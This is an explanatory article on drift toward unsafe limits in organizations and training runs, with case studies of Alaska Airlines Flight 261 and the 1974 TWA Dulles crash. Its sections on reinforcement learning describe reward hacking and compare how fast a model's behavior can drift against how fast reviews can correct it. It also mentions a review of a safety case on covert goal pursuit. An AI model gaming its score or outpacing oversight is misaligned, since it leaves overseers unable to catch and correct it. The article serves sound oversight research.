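# Drift toward unsafe limits in organizations and in learning systems, and the time left to correct it

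## How organizations drift, how they are corrected, and how to compare speeds

In industrial safety research, drift is the gradual movement of normal practice toward an unsafe limit, through steps that each look reasonable at the time. For example, a maintenance department lengthens the interval between inspections because the last one found nothing, or a night crew drops a double check that has never caught an error. Nobody decides to make the plant dangerous, but each new practice works, people stop thinking of it as new, and the next small step starts from there.

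Organizations usually drift over months or years, which leaves some room for correction. An auditor may compare the practice with the rule, a worker may report a near miss, or managers may change what they reward. Computer systems that learn by trial and error also move in small steps, toward whatever receives a high score, and some of those steps go past limits their designers meant to keep. Such a system can make as many trials in hours as a workforce makes in years, so the corrections that work on organizations may not have time to work on it. Judging any single case requires asking how fast the behavior moved, how often anyone looked, how long a correction took, and whether the available time helped.

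### The space of possible practice

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, set out a model of drift that safety researchers still build on. The model grew out of several decades of work on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. It starts from the observation that people at work almost never follow rules to the letter, because whoever writes the rules cannot foresee local conditions or the other tasks competing for workers' time. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, and civil servants can strike simply by following theirs exactly. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. That finding explains little, because the same person routinely broke the same rule without an accident.

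Rasmussen therefore proposed describing the limits and pressures that shape behavior rather than individual errors. His model can be pictured as a flat region in which each point is a possible way of doing the work, and current practice is one point inside it. The region has three edges. The organization goes bankrupt past the first, and the staff cannot bear the workload past the second. The third is the boundary of safe operation, past which people can lose control of the hazard.

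The point moves because people experiment. Conditions change from day to day, so workers try a different order of tasks, a shortcut, or a substitute part. Rasmussen compares these local variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a fluid. Alone, they would only make the point wander. But staff discover which variations save effort, and management steadily pushes for lower cost, so only some variations survive. Both pressures push the point away from the first two edges and toward the third. A safety campaign can push back, and the diagram includes it as a "counter gradient". Rasmussen expected a campaign to hold the point in place only while it continues, since the pressures it opposes never stop.

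People fail to notice that they are nearing the safe limit partly because hazardous plants have several defenses, arranged so that one can fail without an accident. If a crew bypasses one defense, the others hold and nothing visible happens to warn them. The safe limit for one person's work therefore depends on what others have done to the remaining defenses, often in departments that person has no contact with. Rasmussen described this pattern in the case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had impaired the ship's stability. Elsewhere in the company, operations managers had moved the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and they had put the crew under time pressure. Each of these people was economizing sensibly within one department. Rasmussen adds that without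 the act that triggered the accident, another would very likely have triggered it later.

The model is a persuasive explanation of past accidents, but it is a drawing without units and would be hard to refute. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) points out that the diagram leaves open which variables to record, which units to use for changes in practice, and where a measurable boundary would lie. He tries to supply all three for one narrow case, software that retries failed requests. A retry often succeeds, but each one adds load, so engineers cap the share of attempts that may be retries. In two test runs that share was 16.67 percent, well under a cap of 50 percent, but it had just fallen to that value in one run and just risen to it in the other. An inspector who read only the current figure would have passed both without knowing that one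 was heading for the limit. Krasnovsky used scripted faults and administrative caps, and has not yet tied the caps to real service failures. The method also gives the distance to the limit along the current direction but not the time until the software would reach it, so the speed of drift still has to be found in the records of particular cases.

Cook and Rasmussen's *Going solid* (2005), a paper on hospitals, presents a later version of the model that deals with uncertainty about where the accident boundary lies. It adds a line some way inside the boundary, called the margin, which marks what an organization regards as acceptable. In their terms, a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not, crosses the margin but stops short of the boundary. People can argue about where the margin lies and can move it, but they know the boundary only roughly, because only accidents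 show unambiguously where it is. After a painful and public accident, the margin usually moves sharply inward. In long quiet periods it creeps outward, since people take each crossing that ends well as a reason to allow the next. Cook and Rasmussen describe a surgical team that had to cancel an operation after the patient was under anesthesia because the intensive-care bed the patient would need had not come free. The team had started without a bed available because doing so had become routine.

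### Which levels are slow

In Rasmussen's model, the levels above the hazardous process are staff, management, the company, regulators and industry associations, and finally government. He notes that these levels respond to change at different speeds. In 1997 technology was already changing much faster than management structures, and legislation lagged further still. Citing earlier work on the United States, Rasmussen writes that regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop adequate rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, provides a check on that figure. Between 1981 and 2010, the federal agency for workplace safety took from 15 months to 19 years to issue a standard, with an average of more than seven years.

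These figures measure how long an agency takes to write a rule. An inspector may need only days to stop a practice that an existing rule already forbids, so it would be a mistake to use these figures to estimate how long enforcement takes.

American regulators found a way around the delay. A "general duty clause" requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, and leaves the details to the employer. This moves correction closer to the process, because someone near the machinery can decide what the duty requires without waiting seven years for a standard. But the regulator then depends on the company's judgment and honesty. Rasmussen reports public concern that such rules are too loose to enforce, and says that governments typically responded by requiring companies to document how they comply and to disclose the documents,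 which allows inspection from a distance.

### Audits, near-miss reports and changes of culture

Rasmussen treats safety as a control problem, like keeping a furnace at a set temperature. The people in control must know the goal and the actual state of the process, be competent to act on that knowledge, and care enough to do so. He is blunt about the need to know the actual state: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." To compare cases, we can restate these conditions as four plainer requirements for a correction: a record of what happened, a person who notices that something in the record is wrong, a channel from that person to someone with authority, and enough time to act before practice crosses the boundary.

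An audit is a scheduled comparison of practice with a standard by someone outside the daily work. Its record consists of the written standard and evidence of what people did. As the software example shows, that evidence should go back far enough to show which way practice is moving. Audits are usually weaker on the other requirements. The auditor must know the work well enough to notice problems that tidy paperwork hides, and someone must be obliged to respond to the findings.

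An audit can also take a long time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind had published this one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the document for three months. Part of their purpose was to work out how to do such reviews, so a practiced team might be quicker. They raised substantial objections, including that people under ordinary oversight have caused enormous losses without stealth. But they could not establish from the public documents whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, and their review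 had no clear way to influence a decision.

Near-miss reporting relies on the people who do the work to report events that might have ended in an accident. They are there to notice these events but may be unwilling to tell anyone, so a reporting system has to protect those who use it. It also needs someone who collects the reports and can tell which of them matter. That last job is hard. As'ad (2026) observes in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that hospital leaders who see the number of reports rise cannot tell whether safety is getting worse or staff are reporting more. Drift adds another difficulty because the margin moves, as Cook and Rasmussen describe. If a near miss is a crossing of the margin, and the margin has crept outward, then an event that would have alarmed people five years ago now seems ordinary, and nobody reports it.

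A change of culture is a change in what the members of an organization treat as normal, in who has to prove what before work goes ahead, and in what happens to someone who objects. It acts on the margin and on the pressures that produce deviations, while audits and reports address particular deviations. It needs the same four things in a more diffuse form. The record is largely people's memory of how earlier objections ended, and the channel is mostly what managers visibly do. Of the three, it is surely the slowest and the easiest to lose. Cook and Rasmussen note how hard it is to sustain a counter-pressure when operations appear to be going well, and those are the years in which drift happens.

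Rasmussen put more hope in identifying the boundary explicitly, making it visible to the people who work near it, and letting them practice handling it. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping a wide margin that pressure will erode. He was also skeptical of safety equipment that only moves the boundary outward, since people adapt to the extra room and use it up.

### Trials, training steps and checkpoints

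In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training changes the system so that highly scored actions become more likely. The system may control a figure in a simulated game, set prices in a simulated market, or produce text, as a language model does. Training changes the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input.

An episode, which engineers often call a rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, it might run from the statement of a programming problem to the finished program and its score. A training step is one update of the model's parameters, usually computed from many episodes at once. At intervals, the engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that they can examine the run later or restart it from that point.

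This process resembles the one Rasmussen describes. Episodes correspond to the local experiments, and the score corresponds to the cost pressure. Variation produces new behavior, and whatever scores well becomes more frequent. If the score captures the task imperfectly, the same process can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task.

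Training runs differ from organizations in ways that make correction harder in some respects and easier in others. A crew may try only a few variations a week because it also has to get its work done. A training run consists of trying variations, at a pace set by the number of computers. But developers can store every episode in full, while an organization's record of its own conduct is incomplete and biased in its favor. A training run can therefore meet the first requirement of correction unusually easily, but the second is unusually hard to meet. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 training steps with 500 episodes each, a reviewer who read 100 episodes a day would need almost 14 years to read all 500,000.

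### Counting useful looks

Maintenance engineers have worked on a closely related problem since the 1970s. Wang's handbook chapter *Delay Time Modelling* divides a component's life into two stages. In the first, an inspection would find nothing. The second begins when an inspection could first reveal a defect and ends when the component fails. The length of this second stage is the delay time, "a window of opportunity for preventing a failure", and it depends partly on who is looking. If the bracket that holds up a car's exhaust pipe rusts through, a driver who never looks under the car gets practically no warning, while a mechanic might have seen the corrosion weeks or months before. Similarly, someone who watches only the average score of a training run and someone who reads the episodes may get very different amounts of warning about the same change.

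Two further points from Wang apply here. First, inspections miss some defects, and the assumption of perfect inspection failed in almost all the case studies that used the method. Second, inspections take time away from production. In a worked example, two defects a day arise in a plant, each inspection catches a given defect with probability 0.7, and every failure and every inspection stops production for half an hour. A defect gives about 33 days' warning before failure on average, if the chapter's parameter is read as a daily rate. The best interval between inspections is about a week. If the plant inspected more often, the extra inspections would take more time than they saved by preventing breakdowns.

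The arithmetic that follows is this reference's own. It is much cruder than Wang's, and it serves only to compare speeds. It uses three quantities:

- $D$, the drift time: how long it takes from the first detectable deviation to the crossing of the boundary.
- $A$, the interval between looks, where a look is any occasion on which someone or something able to intervene inspects the behavior.
- $L$, the correction lag: how long it takes from a look that finds the deviation to a change that stops it.

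A look helps only if it comes early enough for the correction to finish before the crossing, and that means within the first $D - L$ of the drift. The expected number of useful looks is therefore

$$N = \frac{D-L}{A} \quad \text{if } D > L, \qquad N = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

If the drift may begin at any point in the inspection schedule, the chance of at least one useful look is $\min(1, (D-L)/A)$ when $D$ exceeds $L$, and zero otherwise. If each look finds the problem with probability $s$, $n$ independent looks all miss it with probability $(1-s)^n$.

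In an invented workshop, practice takes 24 months to drift from the first visible deviation to the boundary. An auditor comes every 12 months, and a finding takes 3 months to turn into a change, so $N = (24-3)/12 = 1.75$. At least one useful audit is certain, and there is a 75 percent chance of a second. If each audit has an even chance of detecting the problem ($s = 0.5$), all the useful audits miss it about 31 percent of the time. That risk is high, but even a mediocre auditor who comes once a year is more likely than not to get the workshop corrected in time.

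Suppose, as an invented example, that behavior in a training run drifts to the boundary in 10 hours. A team reviews the run every 168 hours (once a week) and needs 24 hours to act on what it finds. Since $D$ is smaller than $L$, the number of useful looks is zero. More frequent reviews alone would not change this, because the team still could not act on a finding before the behavior reached the boundary. Cutting the lag to 2 hours while keeping the weekly schedule gives a chance of about 1 in 21 of a useful look. With both hourly reviews and a lag of 2 hours, there are 8 useful looks.

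The comparison so far has used clock time. It comes out differently when drift and lag are counted in trials, such as training steps. Suppose the drift in the invented run takes 2,000 training steps, at 200 steps an hour. If the run continues while the team deliberates, a lag of 24 hours amounts to 4,800 steps, more than twice the whole drift. On faster computers, the same lag would cover even more steps. In general, if the drift takes $K$ steps, the run makes $v$ steps an hour, and the lag is fixed at $L$ hours, corrections stop working altogether once $v$ reaches $K/L$, which is about 83 steps an hour in this example.

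But suppose the run stops every 100 steps and resumes only after the review is over and any correction is in place. The team may still take a day, but the system makes no trials during that day, so the lag, counted in trials, is zero. There are $2{,}000/100 = 20$ useful looks, and there would still be 20 on a computer ten times as fast, because the system always waits for the correction. The same applies outside computing. If an airline keeps an aircraft on the ground until an inspector has signed for it, that aircraft makes no flights in the meantime, however slow the inspector is.

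Pausing for twenty one-day reviews would stretch ten hours of training to nearly three weeks, and Rasmussen's pressure toward efficiency will apply to that delay as it does to any other. The pauses would probably become shorter, then rarer, and then depend on an automatic check. Checkpoints help somewhat, because engineers who discover a deviation late can return to a copy of the model saved before it began. This undoes the change in the model, but not anything the system has already done outside the training run.

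### Where the arithmetic fails

Some changes leave no drift time. Cook and Rasmussen took the title of their paper from nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water, which abruptly changes its behavior and makes it hard to control. Something similar happens to a hospital when every bed is full. In one case they describe, a patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive-care bed, the patient in that bed was waiting for a place on an ordinary ward, and the man in that place was ready to go home but waiting for a relative to fetch him. If the hospital had had spare beds, his delay would not have held anyone up. There was no time for a review between the relative's delay and the blocking of the operating room. But the hospital had been full for several weeks by then, and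 anyone could have seen that. When a sudden failure depends on a condition that develops slowly, an inspector has some chance of catching that condition.

The formula $(1-s)^n$ also assumes that the looks are independent. If they are, eight looks that each have a 0.3 probability of finding a problem will all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If all eight rely on the same checklist, and the checklist omits the problem, the eighth look is no more likely to find it than the first. Only an accident shows clearly where the boundary was, so investigators can usually measure the drift time $D$ only afterwards. This makes the arithmetic better for comparing past cases than for predicting the next one.

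More seriously, the people who look may find the deviation and approve it. The formula counts such a look as useful, but it makes matters worse, because the departure from the rule is now officially accepted and the next step starts from there. This happened with the maintenance intervals that contributed to the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, and with the damaged seals that NASA knew about before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*. Looking more often would not have helped in either case unless someone had also judged by a different standard.

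AI companies may also drift in this slower way. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that competition, uneventful past releases, poor internal flow of information and weak outside oversight predispose these companies to drift. They describe the argument as conceptual and concede that "consistency is not proof". Such drift would move through people and procedures over years, slowly enough for audits and incident reports to catch it, whereas a model's behavior can change overnight during training.

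## Alaska Airlines Flight 261 and eleven years of lengthening maintenance intervals

Alaska Airlines greased one part in the tails of its MD-80 jets every 500 flight hours in 1987, but only about every 2,550 hours by 1996. On 31 January 2000 the part failed on Flight 261 from Puerto Vallarta to San Francisco and Seattle, killing all 88 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), gives the date and size of each change to the interval and, for the later ones, the information the reviewers had. We can use these records to work out how fast the interval grew and how many people were in a position to stop it.

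### How the jackscrew failed

According to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash*, the jackscrew is a threaded shaft two feet long and an inch and a half thick. It raises and lowers the front edge of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail that controls the plane's angle of flight. The shaft turns inside a nut of softer metal, and the nut is the part that wears. In laboratory tests, the nut's metal wore roughly ten times as fast without grease. If the nut's threads gave way, nothing else on an MD-80 could hold the stabilizer. A manufacturer of jackscrews for other industries adds a second nut to its safety-critical designs to take the load if the first one strips.

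The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, summarizes the failure. The stabilizer jammed while the plane was climbing. The pilots flew by hand for almost two hours and decided to land at Los Angeles. When they ran the motor that turns the screw, the jam came free, the screw pulled up through the stripped nut, and the plane dived from 31,050 feet. A stop at the lower end of the screw caught against the nut, and the pilots recovered. About ten minutes later, a tube inside the screw broke, and they could not recover from the second dive. About 90 percent of the nut's thread thickness had worn away. Investigators found no working grease in the nut or on the part of the screw that ran through it.

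### Two intervals that grew together

Airlines bundle routine maintenance jobs into packages called checks. A checks are light and frequent, B checks are somewhat larger, and C checks keep the plane in a hangar for several days about once a year. The table lists the greasing interval specified in 1964 by Douglas, which designed the jackscrew, followed by Alaska's intervals.

| Date | Schedule for greasing the jackscrew | Flight hours |
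|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | Douglas specification | 300 to 350 |
| March 1985 | Every second B check | 700 |
| March 1987 | Every B check | 500 |
| July 1988 | Every eighth A check | 1,000 |
| February 1991 | Every eighth A check | 1,200 |
| December 1994 | Every eighth A check | 1,600 |
| July 1996 | Every 8 months | about 2,550 |

The change of March 1987 made greasing more frequent, and so safer, though this looks like a by-product of rescheduling. The airline lengthened the interval between B checks from 350 hours to 500, but began greasing the jackscrew at every B check instead of every second one, so the greasing interval fell from 700 hours to 500. Rescheduling also produced the increases of 1991 and 1994, when the interval between A checks grew from 125 hours to 150 and then to 200. The jackscrew's line in the schedule stayed the same between 1988 and 1996, so anyone who read only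 that line would have missed both increases.

In 1996 the airline began setting the maintenance interval by calendar time instead of flight hours. The nut wears with use, so if the planes flew more, it would now wear more between maintenance visits without anyone deciding to lengthen the interval. The airline's figures imply that flying rose from about 246 hours a month per plane in 1988 to about 318 in 1996. Alaska was the only US airline to set this interval by the calendar with no limit in flight hours.

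The check that should have caught a badly greased nut became less frequent over the same years. Mechanics reverse the load on the stabilizer and measure "end play", the small movement between screw and nut. End play is between 0.003 and 0.010 inch in a new assembly and normally grows by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. The limit is 0.040 inch. Alaska made this check every 5,000 hours in 1985, about every 6,400 by 1988, and about every 9,550 from April 1996. At the time, the manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or about 7,000 hours, whichever came first, but Alaska used only the 30 months. The plane that crashed flew about 6,500 hours between its 1993 and 1995 checks, about 8,500 between the 1995 check and the next in September 1997, and nearly 9,000 between that last check and the crash.

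### Who looked, and what they decided

Alaska's reliability board met every month under a program the FAA had authorized in 1995. The same managers met every two weeks to approve changes to maintenance. They worked from records of delays, pilots' reports, parts removed early and defects found during checks, and they sometimes refused an extension. When the airline lengthened its C checks in 1996, it reviewed the defects found on five sample planes and kept two greasing jobs, on wing doors and elevator hinges, at shorter intervals.

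The interval between jackscrew wear checks was lengthened along with the rest of the maintenance package because the jackscrew had no history of trouble. The airline had never replaced one on an MD-80, and the rules did not require mechanics to record a wear reading that fell within limits. Neither a nut wearing at a normal rate nor one wearing several times as fast would appear in the records until its wear reached the 0.040-inch limit. The NTSB objected that a lack of maintenance history should not justify checking a critical part less often.

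In 1996 the manufacturer, by then McDonnell Douglas, also raised its recommended greasing interval, from 600–900 hours to 3,600. The new recommendation came from an industry group with an FAA chairman. The group had not considered the earlier figure, and nobody had consulted the design engineers, who did not know of the change. The chairman testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval. He also said that the group had extended the C check as a package, without analyzing each job in it.

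Yet in 1984 the manufacturer had written to airlines about three jackscrews that wore out in under 6,000 hours. It blamed poor greasing and repeated its advice to grease every 600 hours. It gave the same advice in 1991 after another early failure. Alaska's maintenance department was already greasing every 1,200 hours when it received the 1991 letter, and three years later the interval went up to 1,600.

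The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Alaska accepted the 1996 greasing interval of 2,550 hours. The airline had shown him the new recommendation of 3,600 hours, which made 2,550 look cautious, although it was about three to four times the older recommendation. The investigators could not determine what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for the increases of 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1997 Alaska also switched to a different grease without all the signatures its own form required, and the inspector later said he did not know that anyone at the FAA had noticed. The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause of the wear.

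Nine FAA inspectors spent ten days at the airline in August 1995 and made 16 findings on matters such as training manuals, record-keeping and repair contracts. In September 1998 a Defense Department team praised the airline's system for monitoring its own maintenance as "strong oversight". In April 2000, after the crash, an FAA team of 15 concluded that the airline had no functional system for this. I would guess that the later team mostly looked harder because it knew something had gone badly wrong, though the system may have deteriorated in those 19 months.

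### The wear check of September 1997

On Saturday 27 September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector at Oakland measured the end play in the jackscrew assembly of the plane that later crashed. They recorded 0.040 inch, exactly the maximum allowed, and the inspector wrote an instruction to replace the nut. The airline kept no jackscrews in stock, and the engineering order cited on the work card applied to a different model. By Monday, staff had written "continue parts ordering (PANIC)" in the shift notes and doubted that the plane would leave on Tuesday as scheduled.

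Early on Tuesday the lead mechanic of the night shift crossed out the instruction and ordered a new measurement. A different mechanic and inspector found 0.033 inch, repeated the measurement five times with the same result, and signed the card. The plane left at 3 a.m. on Thursday.

The lead mechanic later pointed out that 0.040 inch was within the limit, so under the rule nobody should have written up a defect. The inspector who had asked for the replacement was thinking about the next check, two years or more away, and how little wear would put the nut over the limit before then. His reasoning also holds for the lower reading of 0.033 inch. Even at the normal wear rate, 9,550 more hours would bring the nut to about 0.043 inch, past the limit before its next scheduled measurement.

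The five matching measurements also deserve less trust than their agreement suggests. Errors in this check can reach 0.030 inch, about four times the difference between the two readings. The airline had a single tool for loading the stabilizer. The NTSB concluded that the airline had made it in-house, though the airline disputed this, and similar tools made there after the crash gave measurements up to about 0.005 inch too low in some tests. The original tool was no longer fit to test. Repeating a measurement with the same tool and method mostly repeats any errors they cause. In 2002, for example, mechanics checking two Alaska planes got an impossible 0.001 inch on every attempt, about eight times on one plane and six on the other, because they had loaded the tool in the wrong direction.

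### How many looks there were

For the drift-time calculation, we can date the first detectable deviation to July 1988, when Alaska's greasing interval exceeded the recommended range of 600 to 900 hours. The crash came 138 months later. The FAA ordered all US operators of these planes to grease the part every 650 hours eleven days after the crash, but people act faster after a disaster, so we assume that a correction would normally have taken a full year. That leaves 126 months in which detecting the deviation would have left enough time to correct it. The monthly reliability board existed for about the last 57 months before the crash, so about 45 of its meetings came early enough.

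All 45 meetings drew on the same kinds of records, which contained almost nothing about jackscrew wear, so they were not independent chances to catch the problem. Until 1999, the chance of catching it at any one meeting was probably close to zero. At least in 1996, the people who did see the longer intervals approved them.

The count is very different for the wear check. Measured in flight hours, the correction lag is zero, since the plane stays grounded until the repair is done. If the abnormal wear became detectable soon after the September 1997 check, the drift time was nearly 9,000 hours. At Alaska's interval of 9,550 hours, the expected number of useful looks was then about 0.94. There was none, because the next check wasn't due until March 2000, after the crash. At the recommended interval of 7,200 hours, the expected number would have been 1.25, with a check about 1,800 hours before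 the crash. Inspection intervals for airframe cracks usually allow at least two inspections between the first visible crack and failure. By that standard, the interval for the wear check should have been 4,500 hours or less, and even Alaska's 1985 interval of 5,000 hours was too long.

The airline had years to reconsider its maintenance schedule, but the nut on this plane wore out between two scheduled checks. The longer intervals had left no time to find the wear and replace the nut before it failed.

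### Other airlines did the same without trouble

The inspections that the FAA ordered in February 2000 make it harder to conclude that the part wore out only because Alaska greased it too rarely. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* compared the inspection results with each airline's greasing interval.

| Airline | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Aircraft with reportable problems |
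|---|---|---|
| Airborne Express | 500 | 0 of 73 |
| American | 900 | 0 |
| Hawaiian | 1,000 | 3 of 15 |
| US Airways | 2,500 | 0 of 62 |
| Alaska | 2,500 | 6 of 34 |

US Airways had the same interval as Alaska, a larger fleet and no reportable problems. If the six planes with reportable problems had been distributed at random across the two fleets, the chance of all six being Alaska's would have been about 1 in 700, so something other than the interval must have differed. Hawaiian greased more than twice as often and still had a high rate of problems, though the NTSB traced the extreme wear on one of its planes to blasting grit in the grease. The comparison is rough, since it covers one round of inspections and includes problems ranging from grit in the grease to a failed wear check. It is still good evidence that a long interval alone did not wear out a nut.

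The NTSB reached a compatible conclusion from Alaska's own fleet. Most of the airline's MD-80s showed no excessive wear, so a greasing evidently did last eight months when done properly, but some were not. The mechanic who last greased the accident plane's jackscrew, in September 1999, thought the job took about an hour. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, estimated about four and a half person-hours. When investigators asked how he judged that the job was done properly and when to stop pumping grease, he answered, "I don't." Two other Alaska jackscrews turned out to be badly worn, and he had greased one of them. The amount of wear on the accident plane implies that mechanics had also missed or botched at least one earlier greasing.

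A long interval makes every such lapse potentially more harmful. One botched job leaves the nut without fresh grease for 1,000 hours if greasing is scheduled every 500 hours, and for 5,100 hours if it is scheduled every 2,550. An airline with careful mechanics or good luck could therefore use the long interval for years without seeing any harm. This explains how US Airways could have a clean record, and it makes me doubt that comparing Alaska with other airlines would have alarmed a reviewer there. After the final hearing, the FAA maintained that Alaska's intervals fell "well within industry norms", as The Seattle Times reported. That may well have been true, but an industry norm gives little assurance if nobody has checked it against what the part can tolerate.

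### What the extra years bought

Signs of wear began to appear in the airline's records in 1999. Alaska replaced its first worn MD-80 jackscrew in June, after about fourteen years of flying these planes, and two more within ten days in November. After the June replacement, it added the part to its statistical tracking but did not shorten the greasing interval. Also in November, eleven weeks before the crash, the head of the FAA's Seattle office asked for at least four more airworthiness inspectors and warned that the shortage raised the risk of an accident at Alaska.

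The airline and its regulator had more than eleven years to correct the maintenance interval, but they did not, because they treated each year without an accident as evidence for the current practice. In February 2000 the airline still attributed its interval to "demonstrated reliability". If Flight 261 had landed safely, the manufacturer's guidance would have allowed Alaska to extend the interval to 3,600 hours.

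## Near-miss reporting after the 1974 Dulles crash and culture change at NASA

Alaska's maintenance records contained almost no sign that a jackscrew was wearing out. In October 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, had a much plainer warning. They descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. After landing, they worked out what had happened and reported it. About six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. They hit the ridge, and all 92 people aboard died.

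The crash led to a national system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA tried to change its culture after losing the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes how the crew of Flight 514 descended too early on the way to Dulles. The plane was in cloud and still 44 miles from the airport when a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12. The crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only after a point called Round Hill, and the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one of the routes leading to it. The chart's overhead view showed Round Hill and its altitude limits, but the side view omitted them. The captain noticed the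 3,400-foot figure during the descent and decided that the clearance overrode it. The plane hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet.

The October crew had also relied on the side view. The NTSB did not name their airline, but ALPA, the airline pilots' union, identifies it as United. Earlier that year, United had started a program that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them. United staff looked into the crew's report, and a representative spoke to the FAA at the Dulles tower. He left believing that controllers would clear flights for this approach at about 30 miles and follow them on radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. The airline concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent its crews a notice reminding them to check the altitude limits.

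Asking several pilots was a weak test. If one pilot in ten would misread the chart, there is a 59 percent chance that five pilots would all read it correctly. Pilots who know the company is asking about a chart probably also read it more carefully than they would in turbulence.

TWA's pilots did not get United's notice. NASA's anniversary newsletter *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a system for sharing such details between airlines. The FAA had no formal way to receive them either. Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

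The lack of a reporting channel explains only part of the failure, because the FAA already knew about the confusion over approach clearances. The US Air Force had questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970, TWA itself wrote to the FAA that approach clearances that did not specify an altitude were potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known the phrase "cleared for the approach" could mislead anyone, but the NTSB found this contrary to the evidence.

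The time available therefore depends on which warning we start from. The near miss came about six weeks before the crash, and TWA's letter came more than four years before it. A single radio call could also have prevented the crash. About half an hour earlier, another airline's pilot received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude at his position, and landed safely with radar guidance.

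### From a pilot's report to an alert

The FAA set up a reporting program in May 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* says the FAA recognized that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could penalize them, so it asked NASA to act as a neutral third party. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds, in April 1976, 16 months after the crash.

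Anyone in aviation can send in a report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what reporters get in return. If someone has broken a rule, the FAA may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
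- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter for details. Before a report enters the public database, staff remove anything that would identify the reporter, return a dated strip as proof of submission, and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever has the authority to fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It sends an alert bulletin for urgent hazards and a "For Your Information" notice for lesser ones. In 2023, for example, NASA sent a notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

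NASA cannot order a correction, and the briefing gives no typical time from report to repair. According to NASA (2016), it issued 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015 and received 939 responses, a response rate of 42 percent. A response may be only an explanation rather than a correction. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* reports that the FAA and others responded to 108 of 130 alerts, or 83 percent, in the system's first quarter.

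The current procedure would have left little time to prevent the TWA crash. If the pilot had taken the full ten days to report and screening had taken another week, 17 of the roughly 42 days would have passed, leaving 25 for NASA to write an alert and for the FAA or the airlines to act on it. That could have been enough if the analysts had recognized the danger, but they might not have. United had the same report and a strong interest in its own pilots' safety, and it decided that a reminder was enough.

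The volume of reports has grown greatly since then. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a lighter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for about every 246 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter of operation. The lower rate of alerts does not prove that analysts now miss more hazards, since many reports may describe the same event or a harmless one. But analysts clearly have more reports to sort through, and the Flight Safety Foundation quotes the program's managers as saying that flat funding limited how many they could select for public use.

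### Does reporting prevent accidents?

NASA credits the system with contributing to several lasting changes in aviation, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unrelated conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. But the anniversary newsletter calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Airlines have improved their aircraft, training and navigation equipment over the same fifty years, so a falling accident rate would not show how much reporting contributed.

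The reports are a poor measure of how often anything happens. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 1997 paper, describes annual intake rising from about 3,000 reports to 32,000, but that increase doesn't mean flying became ten times as dangerous. Pilots sent 69 percent of the reports in February 2026, while mechanics and controllers each sent about 3 percent. Pilots have an unusually strong incentive to report because doing so can protect their licenses. A system like this would probably collect much more information about missed altitudes than about badly greased jackscrews.

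The immunity is also limited to inadvertent violations, but much organizational drift consists of shortcuts people take deliberately and have come to regard as normal. A mechanic who skips a step to save time can still report it, but is not protected from a penalty.

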